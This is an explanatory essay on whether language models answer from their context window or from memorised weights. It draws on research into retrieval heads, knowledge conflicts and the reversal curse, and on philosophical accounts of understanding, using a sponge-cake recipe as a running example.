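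Masking the retrieval heads had little effect when the model answered exam-style questions directly, with no text to consult, but it lowered scores on questions about news articles too recent to be in the training data. A model can therefore lose much of its ability to read from the context window and still answer from its weights.

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) reports an even clearer result with OLMo-2 7B. The hidden sentence contained a passphrase of five random characters, which no model could have memorised. Masking 87 of the model's 1,024 heads cut its accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. This is a preprint by a single researcher, but the result held in a model from a second family and agrees with the earlier work.

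Researchers agree less about which heads retrieve information. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the retrieval score misses heads that help a model paraphrase, because it counts only exact copying. The paper instead ranks heads by how much attention they direct from the words of the question to the relevant passage. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 heads appeared in the top 32 of both rankings. Masking the top 32 from the new ranking harmed performance more than masking the top 32 from the old one, even in the hidden-sentence test for which Wu and colleagues had designed their score.

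Averages also hide how much the copying heads change from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, checked every head at every step of the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were copying at a typical step, but 238 copied at least once. On average, only about 28 per cent of the heads copying at either of two successive tokens were copying at both.

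When the researchers masked the heads active at each step, retrieval suffered far more than when they masked an equal number of heads with the highest average scores. Masking 20 of the active heads at each step reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, even though other retrieval heads became active in their place. A model copying a recipe may therefore use largely different heads for "225" and "flour", so monitoring a fixed list of heads could miss some of the copying.

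### Removing the card or changing it

Users of a commercial chatbot can't inspect its attention heads, but they can change the prompt and compare the answers. In the removal test, they take the recipe out of the prompt and ask the same question again. If an unusual quantity disappears from the answer, the model needed the recipe in the prompt to produce it. If the quantity stays, the model can produce it without the recipe, but it may still have copied it the first time, as a baker may read from a card they know by heart.

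Even so, the removal test can prevent a serious mistake. Lin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions that required it to combine facts from several passages. The model got 45.6 per cent exactly right with a method that picked out the relevant text, and 25.2 per cent with no passages at all. A reader who saw only the first figure might have credited the passages with all the right answers, when the model could have produced more than half that number from its weights.

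The substitution test leaves the card in the prompt but changes a detail, such as 225 g of flour to 235 g. If the model then writes 235 g, it took the number from the card. If it writes 225 g, it used the number stored in its weights instead. This test can give a clear result even when the model has memorised the recipe.

What the test shows depends on which detail the tester changes, however. Few cooks would object to 235 g of flour, so a model that changes it back has probably fallen back on a more familiar recipe. But if the tester changes two teaspoons of baking powder to two tablespoons and the model writes "teaspoons", it may have recited a stored recipe, or it may have corrected an obvious misprint, which would suggest some grasp of what baking powder does. The tester should also repeat each version several times, because random sampling can change a number, and test each detail separately,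 because a model could easily follow the card for the flour and its training for the oven temperature.

### Familiar and invented recipes

The removal test is more informative if the tester runs it on both a familiar recipe and one that the tester has invented and kept out of the training data. Each recipe can be present in the context window or absent, which gives four conditions.

| | Card in the context window | No card |
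|---|---|---|
| Familiar recipe | A right answer may come from the card, the weights or both. | A right answer comes from the weights, through recitation or through working it out. |
| Invented recipe | A right answer about an arbitrary detail comes from the card. | The model can only guess, so its score shows how much general knowledge of cakes gives away. |

Suppose that each recipe has 20 details to get right. With the card present, the model gets all 20 right for both recipes. Without it, the model gets 16 right for the familiar recipe and 9 for the invented one. These numbers are made up, but they show how to compare the cells:

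$$\text{gain from reading} = S_{\text{invented, card}} - S_{\text{invented, no card}} = 20 - 9 = 11$$

$$\text{gain from familiarity} = S_{\text{familiar, no card}} - S_{\text{invented, no card}} = 16 - 9 = 7$$

General knowledge of cakes was enough for 9 details of the invented recipe, and the card supplied the other 11. The 7 extra details for the familiar recipe suggest that the weights store something about that recipe or similar ones. This inference holds only if the two recipes are equally easy to guess. If the invented recipe has unusual quantities, the familiar one will look more memorised than it is.

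The cell with the familiar recipe and the card present is the least informative and also the most common in ordinary use. A perfect score there fits every explanation, and only changing a quantity on the card can distinguish between them. The cell with the invented recipe and no card checks the whole design. If the model gets arbitrary details right there, either the recipe has leaked into the training data or a copy remains in the context window.

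### When the card and the weights disagree

Researchers have run the substitution test thousands of times, although with facts instead of recipes. They use the term "knowledge conflict" for cases where text in the context window contradicts what is stored in the model's weights. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, many about films and books. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3. With no document in the prompt, they answered between 40 and 62 per cent of the questions correctly.

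Jeripity Venkata then placed a single false sentence before each question. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4 per cent of the time and Claude 99.1 per cent. Ignorance does not explain this, because both models still gave the false answer 98.7 per cent of the time on the third of the questions about the best-known subjects.

In another version of the experiment, the false sentence came after the question and the model's own earlier answer, and the models gave the false answer less often. GPT-5.5 switched to it for 94.6 per cent of the questions about obscure subjects and 71 per cent of those about well-known ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 84.6 and 53.8 per cent.

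Instructions had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer almost every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6.1 per cent of the time, Claude 7.6 per cent and DeepSeek V3 70.8 per cent. Writing "follow this recipe" in the prompt therefore largely determines the result of a substitution test, and the tester learns little about what the model does when a recipe is in the window without such an instruction.

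That study, also a preprint by a single researcher, used one bluntly worded false sentence per question. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) examined how far such results depend on details of the prompt. They tested 31 openly available models with prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised answer was also more common for countries that people write about more, but not in the largest model, Qwen3 32B.

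The wording of the question could matter more than either of these. In Qwen3 14B, replacing the plain question with the opening "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Irrelevant text also had an effect. When the researchers inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of answers from the context rose from 29 to 93 per cent in Pythia 2.8B, an older model. The same kind of filler lowered it in some newer models. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between context and weights is not a stable property of a model, so testing a single wording cannot establish whether a chatbot follows the recipe in its context over one it has memorised.

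They also ran the questions without any false statement, which changed how they interpreted some of the results. Even then, several of the smaller models could not name any book's author correctly. When such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, it seems to be following the prompt over a stored answer, but it has no stored answer to override. The same would be true of a model that follows a changed quantity in a recipe it has never seen in training.

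*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of task in three small Llama models. The models mostly kept to their weights for capital cities but followed the prompt for Olympic medallists, who presumably appear less often in training text. When the models were told in the prompt that a function they normally used was out of date, they still used it in most of the short programs they wrote. A recipe contains both facts and a procedure. If the result for programs carries over to recipes, which nobody seems to have tested, a model might copy a changed quantity from the prompt but keep to the usual method.

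*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025), Augenstein's keynote on her group's research, reports that contradictions between a model's weights and the pages it retrieves are rare in realistic data, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models disregard retrieved text. It also reports that, with real pages, models used long texts less faithfully and favoured pages that closely resembled the question, which real searches often fail to find. For recipes, a long blog post that mentions the oven temperature once may be a greater risk than a page that contradicts the weights.

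Some researchers have tried to find where in a model one source overrides the other. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that "memory heads" bring in the answer from the weights and "context heads" bring in the answer from the prompt, so removing one group would steer the model towards the other source. The paper warned that these heads might also have other functions.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that these two roles are not fixed. They gave the model Gemma 2B false statements about capital cities, either as a single sentence or as a coherent paragraph with supporting detail. Two of the four context heads that were most influential with the single sentence had the opposite effect with the paragraph. Switching off one of these two raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered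 it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

Switching off several heads at once gave erratic results too. With the paragraph in the prompt, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the three most helpful heads raised it to 0.24, but switching off ten raised it only to 0.14. What a head does depends on the information that reaches it from earlier layers, so a researcher can't label a head once and then use its activity to tell whether the model is reading or remembering.

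### What the user cannot see

The removal test works only if the recipe is gone from the whole context window. The window may include text the user never sees, such as search results, the developer's instructions and, in some systems, notes saved from earlier conversations. If a user leaves the recipe out of a new message but stays in the same conversation, the earlier copy is still there. If web search is switched on, the system may fetch the recipe again. In either case, the model may give the same answer by reading the recipe, even though it appears to have memorised it.

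Jeripity Venkata avoided most of these problems by sending each question directly to the companies' programming interfaces, in a new session with no added instructions. An ordinary user can start a new conversation and turn off search and saved notes, but usually cannot check what the developer has added. Outsiders often cannot verify a company's report that its system took an answer from a web page.

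### Glue in the pizza sauce

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to help the cheese stick. People soon found a very similar recommendation in an old joke on Reddit.

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote in a blog post at the end of that month that AI Overviews work with Google's search system rather than simply generating text from training data. She attributed the glue advice to content from discussion forums. On her account, the joke was in the context window and the model copied it from there.

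The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Partial Regurgitation and how LLMs really work*, compared the joke with Google's version and reached a different conclusion. Both recommend an eighth of a cup, but the joke says to mix in Elmer's glue for "a little extra tackiness", while Google's version says to add non-toxic glue for more tackiness. Marcus calls this partial regurgitation and compares it to a student who plagiarises an essay and changes a few words. He uses it, along with the memorised newspaper articles in the *New York Times* lawsuit, to reply to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's claim that neural networks store weights and not text. That reply works only if the joke was in the weights.

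We can't tell which of these accounts is right from the resemblance between the texts. Models paraphrase both what they read and what they have memorised, as Feucht and colleagues showed, so the small changes of wording fit either account. The joke had also been online for years, so the model could have trained on it and then read it again in the search results.

Google could have settled the question. A log of the context window would show whether the Reddit comment was in it. If it was, engineers could have run the same version of the model repeatedly without the comment and counted how often it suggested glue. They could also have changed the eighth of a cup in the comment to a third and checked whether the amount in the answer changed to match. An extraction test with search switched off would show whether the model had memorised the comment. Google does not appear to have published such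 results, and nobody outside the company could run these tests on the system as it was then.

Google's account is still more likely. A model usually needs to train on many copies of a text before it can reproduce the details, and an obscure comment probably had few copies before it became famous. A system that places forum posts in the context window needs only one copy. Google had a reason to prefer this explanation, since it puts some of the blame on the source, but the explanation also fits how the product worked.

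Marcus also claims that the system could not get the joke because it had no knowledge of food, taste or adhesives. A cook would leave out the glue whether they had read about it on a recipe card or remembered it from somewhere else. The system's failure to reject the glue is therefore evidence against its understanding of pizza, whether it had memorised the joke or read it from its context window. But one answer from 2024 is weak evidence for Marcus's broader conclusion that fluent repetition will never amount to comprehension.

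## How learning from training, learning from the prompt and human learning differ

Suppose one model trains on the marmalade sponge page until it can recite the recipe, another receives the page in its prompt, and a person studies it for an evening. All three can then say how much flour the cake needs. They may not do equally well when asked which cake takes 215 g of flour and a spoonful of marmalade, although the page answers that question too.

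Researchers compare these ways of learning by using material that is new to every learner. Nobody can read all of a model's training text to check what it has already seen, so most experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of new texts. Fine-tuning usually includes far less text around each new fact than the original training does, so the results may not hold for everything the model learned earlier.

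### A lesson about chess players

In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, a paper for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, Han and McClelland taught people and models an invented ranking of Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy as chess players. The lesson consisted of true-or-false statements comparing only neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and each pair of names always appeared in the same order.

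The test covered every pair in both orders. Some questions reversed a statement from the lesson, for example by asking whether Einstein is worse than Lincoln. Others required the learner to combine statements. If Lincoln is better than Einstein and Einstein is better than Kennedy, then Lincoln must be better than Kennedy.

Of the 72 people who took part, 54 learned the lesson well enough to be included. They answered 90 per cent of the test questions correctly when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and 86 per cent when it put Presley higher. The researchers also fine-tuned three openly available models with about 70 billion weights each, which scored 79 and 73 per cent respectively. But a fifth of the test questions came straight from the lesson, and the models got essentially all of those right. On the new questions alone they averaged about 73 and 66 per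 cent, where guessing would give 50, and on simple reversals they did no better than guessing.

The same models did better when the lesson was in the prompt. They learned it faster, scoring above 90 per cent on the lesson's own statements within two rounds, while people took ten rounds on average and fine-tuning took 35. But they scored below the people on the test, even when they could reason in writing before answering. They also made more mistakes when the ranking put Presley above Einstein.

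Unlike the models, many of the people had worked out the whole ranking, although nobody had told them to. In a questionnaire afterwards, 37 of the 54 reported that they had kept it in mind during the test. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others and took roughly the same time over every kind of question. The others seem to have recalled separate statements and combined them when necessary, which made them slower on most of the new questions. When the researchers put the finished ranking into the prompt as a single line, Llama 3.1 70B answered almost every question correctly, so it could use a ranking it had not built itself.

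The models date from 2024 and the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, so newer models or fuller training might do better. The study also excluded people who failed to learn the lesson, which favours the human side but makes sense when testing what learners can do with material they have learned. In the same way, a baker who reads five sponge recipes might arrange them from plainest to richest unprompted, and could then compare any two.

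### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the failure on reversals in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The model answered 96.7 per cent of questions correctly when they gave the description and asked for the name, the order used in training, but 0.1 per cent when they gave the name and asked for the description. Thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, because they all kept the original order.

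The way a model trains explains much of this. If A comes before B in a training sentence, the loss includes the term −ln p(B | A), and training adjusts the weights to make B more likely after A. The reversed question depends on p(A | B), the probability of A after B. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}$$

A consistent reasoner who raised the first probability would therefore usually raise the second too. But a language model calculates each probability directly from the text so far, without applying Bayes' rule to its own predictions, so training can raise one and leave the other almost unchanged.

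In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training methods that reduce the reversal curse and found that they work only if the model also has to predict A during training. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries instead of one fact that they could use either way. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, by Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), proposes one such method, in which a model trains on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reversals from almost zero to 50 per cent by changing the training data.

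*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that some facts can't simply be reversed, so a tester has to choose reversed questions with care. Mary Berry's sponge and the Open University's both use one level teaspoon of baking powder, so a model that fails to answer "Berry" when asked whose sponge uses one teaspoon has not made a mistake.

### The same text in training and in the prompt

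Berglund and colleagues also noticed that models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues examined this more systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same texts either as training data or in its prompt. With the invented celebrities from Berglund's 2023 study, the fine-tuned model got almost no reversals right, while the model with the texts in its prompt got nearly all of them right.

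The advantage was smaller on other material. In one test, the researchers took real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the important words with nonsense, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". Reading from the prompt was still better overall, particularly for reversals and for conclusions that combined two facts. But the fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because it could work them out from related facts. A model trained on many connected texts about sponge cakes may likewise answer questions that it could not have answered after training on a single page.

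All these results come from one family of models. A smaller version of Gemini did worse with the texts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on some of the questions, so the advantage of reading depends on how well a model can use a long prompt. Nonsense names also made reading harder, so odd ingredient names in an invented test recipe could lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to baking.

A smaller experiment in the same paper tested whether models could learn a procedure, which is part of what a recipe is. The models had to learn made-up rules for rewriting mathematical expressions and apply them to new combinations. When there were only a few examples, the models did better with the examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew, while the results from the prompt hardly changed. The researchers call these results preliminary,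 but they suggest that the prompt's advantage may be greatest when the model has few examples to learn from.

Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two ways of learning. They had a model read the training texts in its prompt and write down what followed from them, including reversals. They added these conclusions to the training data. Fine-tuning on this data worked much better than fine-tuning on the original texts alone, and in many cases it worked better than reading from the prompt. The people who worked out the chess ranking also drew conclusions while learning, but nobody had instructed them to.

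### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Newer models answer many more reversed questions than GPT-3 did. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that point and checked whether it could supply the missing detail, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. To find out whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in the article's order and two reversed. For each question q, they collected eight answers and calculated the share that was correct:

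$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}}$$

A fact counted as stored if g was above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the article's text. It counted as known only if g was above 0.5 on all four questions without that text.

By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. Facts from rarely visited pages were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from popular pages. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones.

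Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from how they are defined. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each task, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two tasks 99 per cent of the time but all four only 66 per cent of the time. This example overstates the effect because the tasks are not independent, but the proportion of stored facts that models cannot recall is probably still lower than the raw figures.

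The comparison between the two directions avoids this problem, because each direction had two questions. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its stored facts in the article's order and 74 per cent in reverse. The models in the 2023 experiments failed almost completely in reverse, but the two results are not directly comparable. Berglund and colleagues knew that their invented facts had appeared in only one order, whereas the Wikipedia facts may have appeared in both orders in GPT-5's training text. The newer study therefore does not show whether GPT-5 could reverse a fact that its training text contained in only one order. Companies have released newer models since.

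When the same reversed questions came with a choice of answers, they were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models. The models could often recognise an answer they could not produce, much as people sometimes recognise a name they could not recall. Letting the models reason before answering also helped, cutting GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 percentage points to 2. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. Reasoning-trained models used it to recover 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but far fewer of the facts that they had not stored.

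Merely rewording a question made no significant difference. If these results carry over to recipes, a model that can state how much flour the marmalade sponge takes should do so whether the user asks for the "amount" or the "quantity". It may have more trouble naming the cake when given the 215 g of flour.

### Reciting a text without being able to use its facts

Invented documents give researchers more control over what a model has seen. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write about made-up events in several styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and as terse fact sheets. They mixed the documents into ordinary web text at a rate of 5 per cent and trained several small models on the mixture. They used an extraction test to measure how much the models could recite, and multiple-choice questions to measure whether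 the models could use the facts. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents.

The models fitted the fact sheets fastest, but the sheets improved their answers to the questions least. Varied documents about the same events helped more. Similarly, a model might get more usable knowledge from several blog posts that describe the same cake in different words than from a list of ingredients and quantities, even though the list looks easiest to learn from to a baker. The researchers acknowledge that there were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models repeated each sheet more often, which may partly explain the smaller improvement.

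Scores also rose on questions about events that the researchers had kept out of training, though slightly less than on questions about events in the training data. The models had evidently learned something about what these invented stories were generally like, which helped them choose plausible answers. A model trained on many new cake recipes could improve in the same way on a cake it had never seen. A test therefore needs questions about unseen cakes too, so that researchers don't mistake good guesses for learned facts.

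Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, found a larger gap between reciting facts and using them. They invented 500 facts, such as the film director Paxton presenting a new movie concept to the producer Helen and the actor Blake, and fine-tuned ten models on ten versions of each. The models completed a training sentence exactly 76 to 87 per cent of the time when given its opening, but gave the exact answer only 10 to 24 per cent of the time when asked who had played a particular part, such as the director. Training on some of the questions, to make the format familiar, raised the scores on the rest to between 16 and 31 per cent.

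The researchers conclude that the models depend on surface memory and don't understand who did what. The experiment doesn't fully support this because of how they trained the models. They split each sentence at the first verb, gave the model the first part as a prompt and trained it to produce only the second. In the example, the model had to produce "Helen" and "Blake" but never "Paxton", which was the answer to a later question about the director. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest that a model would fail on such a name whether or not it had understood the sentence. The ten versions varied in wording and order, so this may not explain every failure. Asking the same questions with the sentences in the prompt would help to distinguish failures of comprehension from failures of recall.

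### Knowledge that a model does not bring to the task

A model can also fail to use a fact that it would state correctly if asked. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, looked for such failures using pairs of patents that describe different inventions in similar language. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly judged that about 70 per cent of 5,000 pairs described the same invention.

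The researchers then had the model write questions about the background knowledge that would help it tell the patents apart. It answered them on its own in one condition and with passages from scientific papers in another. Even without answers, the questions helped a little. The model's own answers produced most of the improvement, and the papers added a smaller amount. The model apparently had much of the relevant knowledge already but had not used it when judging the patents.

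The patents in every pair were different, so anything that made the model less likely to answer "the same" would have raised its score, whether or not it understood the inventions better. Some of the models were strongly biased towards one answer. Mistral 7B, for example, tended to answer "yes" both when asked whether two patents were the same and when asked whether they were different. The result would be more convincing if the extra questions and answers had also helped the model recognise when two descriptions were of the same invention.

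A model might correctly explain that self-raising flour already contains baking powder, yet leave the recipe unchanged when a user mentions having only plain flour. Asking it first what the flour contributes might be enough to make it add more baking powder. A human cook can forget in the same way, and the same question can remind them.

### What each baker can answer

The baker who recites from memory may need the right cue. This baker can produce every line when asked for the marmalade sponge, but may have no answer when asked which cake takes 215 g of flour. People who know a song by heart similarly have to sing from the beginning to reach a line in the middle. The baker with the card can find the flour quantity and read the title above it. The baker who has thought about how the recipes relate to one another may be able to answer without the card.

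If a model fails a reversed question after the recipe is removed from the prompt, the recipe may still be in its weights. The tester should therefore also ask for the recipe by its title, run an extraction test, and let the model reason before it answers. Success on the reversed question is also hard to interpret, because the training text may have contained the fact in both orders.

A user can sometimes get round the problem by asking the model to write out the whole recipe before asking about it. This puts the recipe in the context window, where models handle reversals much better. The model must recall the recipe correctly, though, since it may follow its own mistake as readily as an error in a recipe it was given.

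## What it would mean to understand a recipe

A model may recall the marmalade sponge recipe from either its name or its 215 g of flour, and still have no grasp of why the cake rises. Understanding can be defined as answering correctly when the recipe or the circumstances change, which is a practical definition for testing. But philosophers have proposed others, and a model could satisfy one definition and fail another.

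### Knowing how to bake

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) against the idea that people act intelligently only by first thinking of the right facts or rules. He imagined a clever chess player who gives a poor player every rule and piece of advice he can think of. The poor player memorises all of it and can recite it, but still plays badly because he doesn't see which advice fits the position or how to apply it.

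A baker can fail in the same way. "Stop mixing as soon as the flour is in" is good advice, but the baker has to recognise when the flour is in. Adding a rule such as "look for streaks of flour" doesn't solve the problem, because the baker has to apply that rule too. Ryle argued that if every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of consulting a rule, nobody could ever begin. He concluded that knowing how to do something cannot be reduced to knowing that certain things are true, and gave cooking omelettes as an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* counts recipes among the instructions he had in mind.

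Some philosophers, known as intellectualists, reply that know-how is knowledge of facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, they point out that people often use a fact without stopping to consider it, as when they turn a doorknob to leave a room. A harder case for them is a beginner who watches a swimmer and learns, correctly, "that is a way in which you could swim too", because the beginner then knows a relevant fact but still can't swim.

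Many intellectualists answer that the beginner doesn't represent the fact in a practical way. One of them, Carlotta Pavese, compares practical representations to computer programs, which break a task into steps that the machine can already carry out. By that comparison, "cream the butter and sugar" is a practical instruction only for someone who can cream butter.

A language model can't cream butter, but it does write recipes, adjust quantities and answer questions. Ryle regarded making judgements as an activity that people can do well or badly, so on his account a model could know how to adapt a sponge recipe without knowing how to bake a sponge. Stating that baking powder makes cakes rise would be poor evidence of that know-how, since the bad chess player can recite true statements too. An adapted recipe that works would be better evidence, and preferably there would be several, since one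 could succeed by luck. Löwenstein, in *Know-how as Competence*, reads Ryle as requiring more than success. On this reading, know-how is an ability to do something well that is guided by an understanding of what doing it well takes.

### Knowing why the cake rises

The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities that go beyond repeating a sentence such as "the cake sank because it came out of the oven too early". A baker who understands why the cake sank can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can predict that a cake taken out early will sink, and can suggest early removal as the cause when a cake has sunk. They can also reason in both directions about similar cases, for example by predicting that a much deeper cake will sink if it bakes for only the usual 25 minutes.

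With a language model, the similar cases are the most informative, because a memorised explanation could be enough for all the others.

James Woodward's account also relies on changes. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review of what it could mean for an AI system to understand something, describes him as holding that seeing how things are connected comes down to answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. That includes knowing which changes would make no difference. Using brown eggs instead of white ones doesn't affect a sponge, but using two eggs instead of four does, and somebody who expects both changes to matter has not understood what the eggs do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applies a similar standard to AI. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* reports that,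 at a scientific meeting in Denver, she described the core of understanding as being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation.

### A small causal model of the cake

A causal model represents what causes what, so that someone can work out the effect of a change. A causal model of the sponge needs only a few parts. In the heat, baking powder gives off gas that swells the bubbles in the batter. The bubble walls stretch until the egg and starch set and make them firm. If the walls stretch too far before they set, they break, the gas escapes, and the middle of the cake sinks. The middle also sinks if the baker takes the cake out while the walls are still soft.

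Three times therefore decide the result, all measured from when the tin goes into the oven. The middle of the cake sets at t_set, its bubbles would burst at t_burst if they were still soft, and the baker takes the cake out at t_out. The cake keeps its height if

$$t_{\text{set}} < \min(t_{\text{burst}},\ t_{\text{out}})$$

More baking powder makes t_burst earlier, because the bubbles fill faster. Deeper batter delays both t_set and t_burst in the middle of the cake, because heat takes longer to get there. The times below, in minutes, are invented to show how the model works.

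| Cake | Soft bubbles would burst | Middle sets | Cake leaves the oven | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the recipe | 26 | 20 | 25 | Keeps its height |
| Three times the baking powder | 17 | 20 | 25 | Sinks in the oven |
| All the batter in one tin | 52 | 40 | 25 | Sinks after it comes out |

The recipe specifies two teaspoons of baking powder but does not describe what happens with six. A rule that more baking powder means more rise predicts a taller cake, but the causal model predicts a sunken one, because the bubbles burst three minutes before the batter around them would have set.

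It also gives an answer for a cook who has only one 20 cm tin and puts all the batter in it. After 25 minutes the top may look done, but the middle will take another 15 minutes to set. The cake needs longer, and probably a cooler oven so that the outside does not burn.

The third answer is about opening the oven door. If the cook opens it after 10 minutes, the cooler air makes the gas contract while the walls are soft, and the cake may sink. After 23 minutes the walls have set, so a quick look does little harm. Many cooks know to keep the door shut, but the model also gives the reason, which shows when the advice stops mattering.

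The model leaves a lot out, including sugar, which delays setting. It also can't always predict the result without measurements. If the cook adds too much baking powder and turns up the oven, the heat makes both the bursting and the setting happen sooner, and which comes first depends on numbers the model doesn't include.

A system that had learned only which ingredients appear together in published recipes would probably get the baking powder question wrong. Recipes with plain flour list more baking powder than recipes with self-raising flour, but both cakes rise because somebody adjusted the quantities until they did. Among recipes that work, the amount of baking powder is therefore a poor predictor of the cake's height. To predict what happens when a cook changes only that amount, the system must have learned what baking powder does or been trained on descriptions of failed cakes. Language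 models are trained on many such descriptions, so a right answer to any one of these three questions could still come from memory.

### Levels of understanding a procedure

A recipe is a procedure, and *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2025) proposes five levels of understanding for one kind of procedure, the algorithm, which specifies exactly how to calculate something. One of the paper's examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. The levels depend only on what a person or machine can do with its stored representation of the algorithm, whatever its form. The right-hand column below adds equivalents for the sponge recipe.

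| Level | Task for Euclid's algorithm | Equivalent for the sponge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 | Give the quantities for half a cake |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Find it for 462 and 948, showing each step | Work out the quantities for a 25 cm tin, showing each step |
| 3. Representation | Write a program that finds it for any two whole numbers | Write instructions that work for any size of tin |
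| 4. Example or explanation | Find the number below 55 that takes the most steps when paired with 55, or explain the method to a weak student | Describe a change that makes the cake sink, or explain to a child why it rises |
| 5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning | Decide whether doubling the larger number always adds steps | Decide whether two different recipes would give the same cake, and explain why |

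Reid and Vempala note that a fixed script could reach the first three levels. Recipe websites already use such scripts to recalculate every quantity when a reader changes the number of servings, and nobody thinks the scripts understand the recipe. A chatbot that prints a flawless recipe and scales it correctly has therefore not yet given much evidence of understanding. The two highest levels match what Hills and Woodward ask for.

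The researchers tried the scale on 23 students and on three versions of GPT that are now several generations old. The students' scores fell steadily from the first level to the fifth, and doctoral students did better than undergraduates mainly at the top two. The GPT models were better at writing programs than at working through examples, the reverse of the students. Reid and Vempala suggest that the models were better at programs because their training text contains so many for well-known algorithms. A language model's success at one level therefore does not guarantee success at the levels below, and a chatbot might write an excellent recipe but miscalculate the quantities for a larger tin.

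One question at the fourth level asked for a network on which a certain route-finding algorithm would need exactly six routes. Six of the nine students gave the obvious answer, a network with six parallel routes from start to finish, and the other three didn't try. None of the GPT models' networks worked. The students probably saw what kind of network was bound to need six routes, without running the algorithm in their heads. Similarly, a baker who wants a cake to sink can decide to change the baking powder without imagining every possible change.

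### Right answers without understanding

All these accounts rely on what somebody can do, and some philosophers argue that no amount of correct behaviour is enough. Chen and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of real measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

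where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. Because the formula ignores air resistance, EQUATION gets 76 per cent of the answers right in a test, while LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent. If understanding consists in performance, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If it consists in having the right kind of model inside, EQUATION does, because it represents how distance depends on time.

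A table of 200 test bakes could be more accurate than the causal model of the sponge in the same way, since it contains measured results and the causal model is crude. The causal model's advantage would show on a cake that is not in the table. Someone who defines understanding by performance can therefore also favour the causal model, as long as the test includes new cases.

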